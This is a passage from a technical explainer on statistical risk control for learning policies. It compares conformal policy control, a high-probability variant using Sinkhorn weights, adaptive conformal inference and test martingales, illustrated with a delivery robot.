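The search stops at the first failure because an operator who tried every cap and took the highest one that passed would favour caps whose estimated risk was too low by chance. The imaginary episode allows for the unknown next loss. With 1,000 calibration episodes, it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the robot's estimated breach rate. With 20 episodes and a typical number of breaches, it uses up so much of the tolerance that the share of direct routes can rise only from 20% to about 22%.

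If losses lie between 0 and $M$, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss under the chosen cap is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,M-\alpha)\,\rho .$$

Here $\rho$ is the average relative change in the cap when one observation replaces another. If $\rho$ is 1%, the robot's limit rises from 15% to 15.85%. The guarantee averages over contexts and calibration sets, so it does not bound the risk of a particular delivery. It also requires exact weights, which take too much computation after many updates, so in practice the method treats past episodes as draws from a mixture of the past policies.

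One experiment on conformal policy control, unlike those on test martingales, used a policy that was learning during the experiment. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated biomolecular design task and was trained further after each round, using feedback on its proposals. The share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80% without a cap, but a cap kept it under control at the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% even gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such tolerances make sense when a failure uses up one simulated test, but the results are little evidence of how well the method would work for a robot that may breach its bound in only 1% of episodes.

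A robot also cannot discard a completed drive the way a language model can discard a drafted sequence. A robot that reacts to traffic would have to cap the ratio at every step, and these ratios multiply over the episode. To keep a 200-step episode's ratio below 4 with the same cap at each step, the new policy could make each chosen action only about 0.7% more likely.

### From average risk to high probability

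A limit on expected loss can still allow a bad policy. If nine out of ten deployed policies breach the bound in 5% of episodes and the tenth breaches it in 55%, the average rate is 10%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability that the deployed policy's risk exceeds the tolerance.

The method starts with a finite list of candidate policies and estimates the risk of each from weighted past losses. It then adds a safety margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate on the list. To find the margin, it multiplies each episode's contribution to the estimates by a random number from a normal distribution, records the largest resulting error among the candidates, and repeats this many times. For a 10% chance of failure, the margin is the value that 90% of these errors stay below. The operator may then deploy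 any candidate whose estimate plus margin is within the tolerance, for example the one with the highest reward. If no candidate qualifies, the safe policy runs.

This guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds. The proof also assumes that the data-collecting policies settle around a fixed reference policy, so it doesn't cover a policy that keeps changing substantially.

The second improvement reduces the computation needed to find the weights. The exact calculation sums over every order in which the episodes could have occurred. Guo and colleagues instead set up a table with one row per policy and one column per episode, and enter the probability that each policy would have chosen each episode's action. They then apply the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. The last row gives the weights for the candidate policy. The calculation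 keeps the learned policies fixed and reorders only the data, which avoids retraining the policy for every order.

The approximation can be poor for tiny samples. Suppose each policy produced one robot episode, and one of the two episodes is direct while the other is roundabout. The exact probability that the direct episode came from the new policy is 94%, but the Sinkhorn weight is 80%, which would understate the risk. With 1,000 episodes from the old policy, the error in the relative weights is less than half a percent.

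In one test, a policy learned to classify breast tumours, with a limit of 4% on the share of cancers it missed. It began with 50 cases and received 20 more per round. The version of the method that controls average risk stayed below the limit from the start, while the competing methods needed more data to get there. The high-probability version had the lowest risk in this test and in two others, on choosing stocks and answering safety questions. The tumour and stock policies learned from feedback, but the safety test used a fixed sequence of language models.

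### Correcting the bound after every episode

One of the competing methods used adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. It needs neither a sensitivity constant nor action probabilities, because it corrects the bound after each episode instead of predicting the effect of an update. Let $a_t$ be the failure rate used to compute the bound for episode $t$, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the episode breaches the bound and 0 otherwise. Then

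$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, a breach lowers the rate by 0.9 percentage points, which raises the next bound, and a safe episode raises the rate by 0.1 points. Adding up the steps over $T$ episodes gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha=\frac{a_1-a_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The rate $a_t$ cannot fall far below 0, because once it is negative, the bound is infinite and the next episode cannot breach it. It cannot rise far above 1 for a similar reason. The difference on the left therefore shrinks to zero whatever the policy or the environment does. If $a_1$ is 0.1, the breach rate over the first 1,000 episodes is at most about 11.1%.

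But this is an average over time, and the breach rate is still about 39% in the first episode after the harmful update. If the calibration set stays fixed, $a_t$ has to fall from 10% to about 1.1%, the share of old costs above 2.28, before the bound is right for the new policy. By the formula above, about nine extra breaches occur during that fall, roughly as many as occur before a Simple Jumper alarm. A step size of 0.05 would reduce this to about two, but then three breaches in a row would make the bound infinite even if nothing had changed.

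### What each method needs

| Method | What the operator must know | What must not change | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened bound | A limit on how strongly costs react to the policy | How the environment reacts | The next policy, for most calibration sets |
| Conformal policy control | Action probabilities under each policy | The mix of contexts, and the costs of each action in each context | Expected loss at the next update |
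| High-probability version | The same | The same, and the policies must settle | The deployed policy, after many rounds |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing | Nothing | The long-run average only |
| Alarm, then recalibration | Nothing about the update | The frozen policy's costs after the alarm | Episodes after recalibration, but not those between the change and the alarm |

The sensitivity constant suits planners whose behaviour changes smoothly, but not a robot that switches routes after a tiny change in its parameters, because the switch can change costs abruptly. A cap on the likelihood ratio can handle such switches if the policy chooses its actions at random with known probabilities. The cap doesn't work for a deterministic planner, because any new action has probability zero under the old policy.

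An operator with trustworthy information of either kind should use it before the update. But both methods assume, without checking, that the environment follows the same rules as before.

### Where a test martingale helps

Prinster and colleagues suggest using conformal martingales to detect changes in the contexts, which works well with a learning policy. If the robot's actions don't affect which deliveries come next, the contexts can stay exchangeable however the policy learns, so an ordinary martingale with a growing reference keeps its false-alarm guarantee. Lyft's matching policy doesn't meet this condition, because each match affects the next ones.

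The outcomes of a given action can also change, and a weighted martingale can detect this. For example, the worn brake would raise the capped delivery robot's overall breach rate from 15% to 23%, even though the robot's action probabilities are exactly as planned.

A betting test can also check the sensitivity constant. If the constant is large enough and the calibration set is good, each new episode breaches the widened bound with probability at most 10%, whatever happened before. The operator can therefore bet on breaches at odds that are fair for a rate of 10%. The capital can carry over from one policy version to the next because the 10% limit applies to each, which helps when versions last only 21 episodes. With an alarm threshold of 100, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1% plus the chance that any round has a bad calibration set. An alarm means that the constant is too small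 or the environment has changed. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the constant is large enough, since a small error may cause few breaches.

This check is harder to apply to conformal policy control because its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. The odds must therefore be set so that the bets are fair at a rate somewhat above the tolerance.

An ordinary martingale on the costs adds little to either method. In one, the operator has deliberately let the robot's breach rate rise from 10% to 15%, so even a test that used only breaches could raise an alarm after about 380 episodes when the robot is performing as planned. The other, adaptive conformal inference, makes no assumption for the martingale to test, and its own failure rate $a_t$ already shows the operator when the bound has had to rise.

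The operator of a real vehicle steered by a deterministic neural network may have neither a credible sensitivity constant nor a usable likelihood ratio. They can still test each update offline and release it gradually, but they have no guarantee for individual episodes until they freeze the new policy and calibrate on episodes collected under it.
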